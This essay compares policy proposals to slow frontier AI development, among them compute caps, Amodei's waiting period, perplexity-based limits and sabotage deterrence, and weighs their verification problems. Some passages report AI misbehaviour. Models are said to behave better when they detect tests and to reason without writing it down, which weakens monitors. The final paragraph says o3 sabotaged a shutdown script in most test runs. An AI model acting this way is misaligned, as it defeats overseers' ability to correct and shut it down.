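| MIRI's halt | Computing power per training run, and some research | Chip tracking, inspections, spying | Badly, unless the research limits work | When developers can proceed safely, perhaps after decades |
| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a new model to improve the next | Evaluators inside the company | Slows AI more as research speeds up | After 14 to 90 days for each model, unless extended |
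| OpenAI's capability limits | How well a model predicts text, plus other tests | Undecided | Misses gains from later stages of training | At a safety milestone, when a new limit takes over |
| Threatened sabotage | Any bid for dominance through AI | Spying | Badly, if projects become smaller or better protected | No set end |

### A cap on computing power

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a halt led by the United States and China. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations (single steps of arithmetic). Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. People could keep using existing models.

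The cap is low by current standards. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as many operations as the cap allows, and training OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B took about five times as many. Scher and colleagues prefer a low cap because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think setting the cap too high would do far more harm than setting it too low.

Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few companies can make, so governments could track new chips from the factory. To find existing ones, they could use sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running at 40% of that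 speed would need almost five years to reach the cap. Anyone trying to reach it much sooner would have to hide a much larger cluster.

Inspectors at monitored sites would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would probably need continuous physical access at first. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this checking.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if America and China were the only countries to pause, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want the coalition to bring in nearly every other country by offering access to AI infrastructure to those that join and using sanctions if necessary.

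The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely. That condition is much harder to meet than the one biologists set in 1974, which required only workable precautions. Researchers would have to solve a problem that Scher and colleagues think is nowhere near solved, and governments might disagree about whether they had succeeded. Fearon's model also predicts that governments would bargain hard over terms that could last for decades. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

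### Why a fixed cap ages

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the amount needed halved about every eight months. At that rate, a fixed cap on training compute would allow roughly three times as much effective computing power each year as the year before.

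METR found that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, which suggests that r has risen. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the new pace is plausibly 1.3 to 3 times the old one. If efficiency gains have also doubled in pace, gains that used to take two years now take one, and r is 3 × 3, or 9. Across METR's range, r would be about 4 to 27.

This inference is rough because METR measured what the models could do, and some of the improvement may have come from more computing power. But a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, said efficiency gains seemed to be "one very large component" of the acceleration.

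| Annual factor r | Growth in effective cap after 2 years | After 4 years | Time until a run at the 10²⁴ cap matches one of 10²⁶ today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 times | 81 times | 4.2 years |
| 4 | 16 times | 256 times | 3.3 years |
| 9 | 81 times | 6,561 times | 2.1 years |
| 27 | 729 times | 531,441 times | 1.4 years |

The last column uses 10²⁶ operations because most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Many took far fewer. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed this in December, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report. A permitted training run could therefore match many of this year's models within about four years if r is 3, and within about two if r is 9. GPT-5 had already shown that a better model doesn't always need a bigger run, since it used less computing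 power in pretraining than its predecessor, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

Efficiency would probably improve more slowly under a cap, because researchers need computing power to test new methods. Governments could also lower the cap to offset efficiency gains. If r is 3, they would have to cut it to about 1.2 × 10²² operations after four years, close to the draft's monitoring threshold. The limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall in the same proportion, from 16 chips to a fifth of a chip.

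### Limiting research as well

Because a cap on computing power would become less effective as algorithms improved, Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research that would advance frontier AI or make the agreement harder to verify. Without such restrictions, competition would move from chips to algorithms, much as it moved from missile launchers to warheads after SALT I. If the restrictions halved the rate of progress, r would fall from 3 to about 1.7, and after four years the cap would allow 9 times as much effective computing power as it did at the start, instead of 81 times.

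Governments would first have to define which research is forbidden. A method that makes training cheaper helps a company build a dangerous model, but it also helps a hospital build a small model for reading scans. A method for training one model across many small sites might look like ordinary engineering, though it would help someone breaking the rules avoid large data centres. Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible. Narrow rules interfere less with harmless work but make it easier to pass off forbidden work as permitted.

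Governments would then have to enforce the restrictions in companies, universities and private homes. Scher and colleagues point to existing restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research. In those fields, inspectors can often look for controlled materials, but a new training algorithm may be a few pages of code.

Automated research makes this harder. The agreement would let people keep using existing models, which can already do AI research. An inspector might confirm that a data centre was only running old models while those models were searching for better training methods. Enforcing the ban would mean checking what people asked the models to do, which is much more intrusive than counting chips. Scher and colleagues thought their design would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that advances in AI could weaken it.

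### A wait between generations

Under Amodei's waiting period, Anthropic waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving future models, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The company can still use the model for safety and security work during that time, and the rule doesn't limit a model's size or ability. Amodei calls the rule an experiment. It is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, and the wait may become longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

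Amodei proposes a law that would impose an initial wait of about 60 to 90 days on any model significantly more powerful than earlier ones. A government agency could extend the wait considerably, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). He compares the rule to the control rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

The comparison is apt, because the wait costs more time as AI gets better at research. Suppose a new generation takes 180 days of research with the newest model, which works twice as fast as the previous one. During a 90-day wait, the old model does 45 days' worth of the work. The new model then does the remaining 135 days' worth, so the generation takes 225 days. Now suppose that progress has accelerated. A generation takes only 30 days, and each model is ten times as fast as the last:

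| | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress: 180-day generations, new model twice as fast | 180 days | 187 days | 225 days |
| Fast progress: 30-day generations, new model ten times as fast | 30 days | 43 days | 111 days |

A 14-day wait barely matters today but would lengthen each generation by about 40% in the faster case. The rule would therefore have more effect as development speeds up, and a company can try it alone without falling far behind, though a rival that used its new models immediately would still gain something. The day before Amodei announced the rule, Google DeepMind had attributed Gemini's latest gains to self-improvement.

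The rule applies to how researchers use a model internally, so outsiders couldn't detect a breach by looking at a company's products. Evaluators would need to see records of internal use and judge which work counted as safety research. Research that makes a model better at following instructions may also make it more useful for building the next one.

The starting date could also cause problems. A company might rely on a partly trained model, or release many small improvements, none significant enough to set a starting date. A law would have to cover these cases.

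Unless the agency steps in, each waiting period also ends on a set date, whether or not anyone has shown that the model is safe. Amodei would add a separate rule to slow frontier development as a whole. The law could cap the computing power companies use to improve capabilities, or forbid them to train or deploy models above a certain level of ability without adequate safeguards. He prefers the second option, with a regulator setting the levels.

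### Limits measured by perplexity

A rule based on AI ability needs a way to measure that ability. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text it hasn't seen before. If a model gives one correct token a probability of one half and the next one eighth, its perplexity over the two is 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. For both measures, lower numbers mean better predictions.

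On OpenAI's own codebase, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. When the loss reached about 0.76, OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Between GPT-3.5 and those models, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 equally likely tokens to 2.1. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

He wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Developers would then set the next limit. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman also want evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people. They think passing the first limit should depend on how well people can monitor the models.

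This design suits an open-ended race because it assumes that developers will keep reaching new limits. It also covers a case that a cap on computing power would not. If a company found a way to pretrain a much better model on far fewer chips, the model's loss would fall and the limit would still apply. Pachocki thinks a burst of such discoveries could come as soon as 2027.

But perplexity misses what happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes OpenAI's disclosure and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve, but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. His first is that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives these figures from his article, which score ability on an index that Anthropic uses internally:

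| Model | Loss in pretraining | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit based on loss alone would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time.

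Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat by adjusting the training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained just as capable. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the exercises in which a model practises for rewards, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. The consultant Ben Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the delay to find better training methods. They would then advance quickly once the limit rose, much as the Soviet Union did after preparing in secret during the nuclear test pause.

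Kaplan also reports that Anthropic's larger models score better on automated tests of misalignment, which suggests that a limit on pretraining might hold back better-behaved models. He adds that larger models are better at noticing when they are in a test, so they may behave better only when they know they are being tested. Stronger pretrained models can also do more reasoning without writing it down, so OpenAI's monitoring milestone may get harder to reach as models approach the limit.

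Companies can't compare their figures directly either. Davidmanheim (2026) observes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90, the one that divides it into 100 tokens has an average loss per token of 0.90, and the one that divides it into 125 has 0.72. Measuring loss per letter would fix this, but inspectors would also need a shared set of texts that no company had used in training.

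Pachocki acknowledges most of these problems and wants to use other measurements alongside perplexity. Kaplan suggests combining Amodei's waiting period with measurements of finished models' overall ability, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. The two companies are fairly close on measurement but less so on enforcement. Amodei wants a law, while OpenAI hasn't explained what role the government would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Reuters also found that Pachocki's proposal didn't specify the milestone or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

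### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, argues that the threat of sabotage can restrain AI development without an agreement. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. In their view, no great power would let a rival use AI to gain dominance. A threatened state could spy on the rival's project, interfere with training through hackers or insiders, and attack the data centres if nothing else worked. Rivals who expected this would hold back. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the great powers.

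In a repeated game, the punishment for cheating is that the other side resumes racing, but this threat is weak against a government that cheats and keeps its lead. Sabotage could take away that lead, so in principle it could deter cheating even in a race with a finish line. However, the sabotage would have to happen before the race ended. If automated research turned a small lead into a decisive one within weeks, a rival that took months to notice the cheating would act too late.

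In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Wildeford and Delaney doubt that AI development would produce a signal as clear as a nuclear launch, or that sabotage would reliably stop a project. Arnold similarly argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies may miss a real breakthrough, or mistake ordinary research for one and provoke an unnecessary attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence doesn't need perfect information and that governments can clarify over time what they won't tolerate. Their reply is reasonable if progress is slow, but less so if models can improve quickly inside data centres that look the same from outside.

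The threat is also credible only if governments believe in a finish line. Bombing a data centre to avoid being six months behind would risk a war over a lag that might soon disappear. Officials might take that risk if they thought the lag would be permanent, which would make a false alarm especially dangerous. Efficiency gains would also weaken the threat, because a project that needed fewer chips would be easier to hide or move underground.

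### What inspectors would learn

Three of the four designs would work better with inspections, but inspections can make the inspected country less secure. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspectors must see enough to be sure that a country is complying, but not so much that they endanger its security. If one side needs to see more than the other can safely reveal, they can't reach an agreement, even if both would rather stop arming. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, where inspectors looking for hidden weapons could also have learned things useful for attacking the government.

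AI companies already face this problem when they invite outsiders in. Anthropic gave METR sensitive internal data for a study of research speed, then redacted much of the report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing what was driving the acceleration might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Companies also restrict the evaluators who work inside them, partly to protect intellectual property, as thezvi notes. A Chinese inspector at Anthropic, or an American one at DeepSeek, would presumably see much less than these evaluators do.

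Counting chips avoids most of this difficulty, because the number of chips in a building reveals little about the algorithms running on them. Governments can already estimate that number from purchases and electricity use. But saboteurs could use a full list of data centres to choose targets, so threats of sabotage could make governments less willing to sign an agreement that depends on such a list.

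An inspector inside a data centre who can tell training from ordinary use might also learn how a company trains its models, or when an intelligence agency is unusually busy. A tamper-resistant device could reveal less by reporting only whether a training run had passed the limit. Both countries would have to trust that the device contained no hidden way to copy data or disable the chips, so they would probably need to design and test it together. Scher and colleagues treat such devices as something the coalition would still have to develop, and they list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their proposed agreement.

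Coe and Vaynman's problem applies fully to restrictions on research, because an inspector can hardly confirm that nobody is developing a better algorithm without seeing developers' existing ones. Chip counts are the safest information to share, but the cap they verify becomes ineffective within a few years. Keeping it effective would require the inspections that governments have most reason to refuse. An agreement verified mainly by counting chips therefore seems more practical for a pause of a year or two than for a halt lasting decades.

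### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, think even a short agreement would hurt the United States. They argue that China wants AI arms control because limits help whichever country is behind, and because American courts would make American companies obey a treaty while the Communist Party ignored it at home. They compare the violations they expect from China with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's record during the Cold War.

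Dodge and Hochberg call it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that governments can count and cap. The same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, with no difference that an inspector could count. Countries compete over chips, model weights, engineers and electricity, and Dodge and Hochberg think none of these is suitable for inspections or caps. They want the United States and its allies to develop AI as quickly as possible while denying China advanced chips, the tools to make them and cloud access to them.

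An American engineer who discovered a secret training run could go to a journalist or a court much more safely than a Chinese engineer could. Because of this difference in legal protection, an agreement to limit AI development would have to rely on evidence that doesn't depend on whistleblowers, such as chip records and physical inspections.

The argument about legal briefs and phishing works well against a ban on harmful uses but less well against MIRI's cap, which limits the size of a training run whatever the model is for. The export controls that Dodge and Hochberg want also depend on knowing where chips are. They report that at least eleven Chinese organisations had sought restricted American chips through cloud services, and that Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing Nvidia chips. If governments can't track chips well enough to verify a cap, they will also struggle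 to enforce export controls.

China's behaviour doesn't quite fit their account either. Its government has called for international AI governance, but its spokesperson rejected Amodei's proposal to slow frontier AI development as unfair. A government that expected to gain by signing limits and breaking them might have welcomed the proposal.

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its companies without necessarily needing an agreement with China, because Chinese companies rely so heavily on following American ones. Regulating alone would avoid the problem of Chinese cheating, but only if the slowdown were small enough for American companies to keep their lead.

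Denying China chips would also give the United States only limited time. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's advantage in these technologies has a half-life of five to ten years. With a half-life of five years, a quarter of the advantage would be left after ten. The United States could use that time to race or to negotiate while it still had something valuable to offer.

Denial also wouldn't make American models easier to control. Dodge and Hochberg describe tests in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. They take this as a sign that AI is starting to protect itself, yet still recommend going as fast as possible. That advice makes sense only if a Chinese lead is more dangerous than a loss of control, and they don't compare the two risks.
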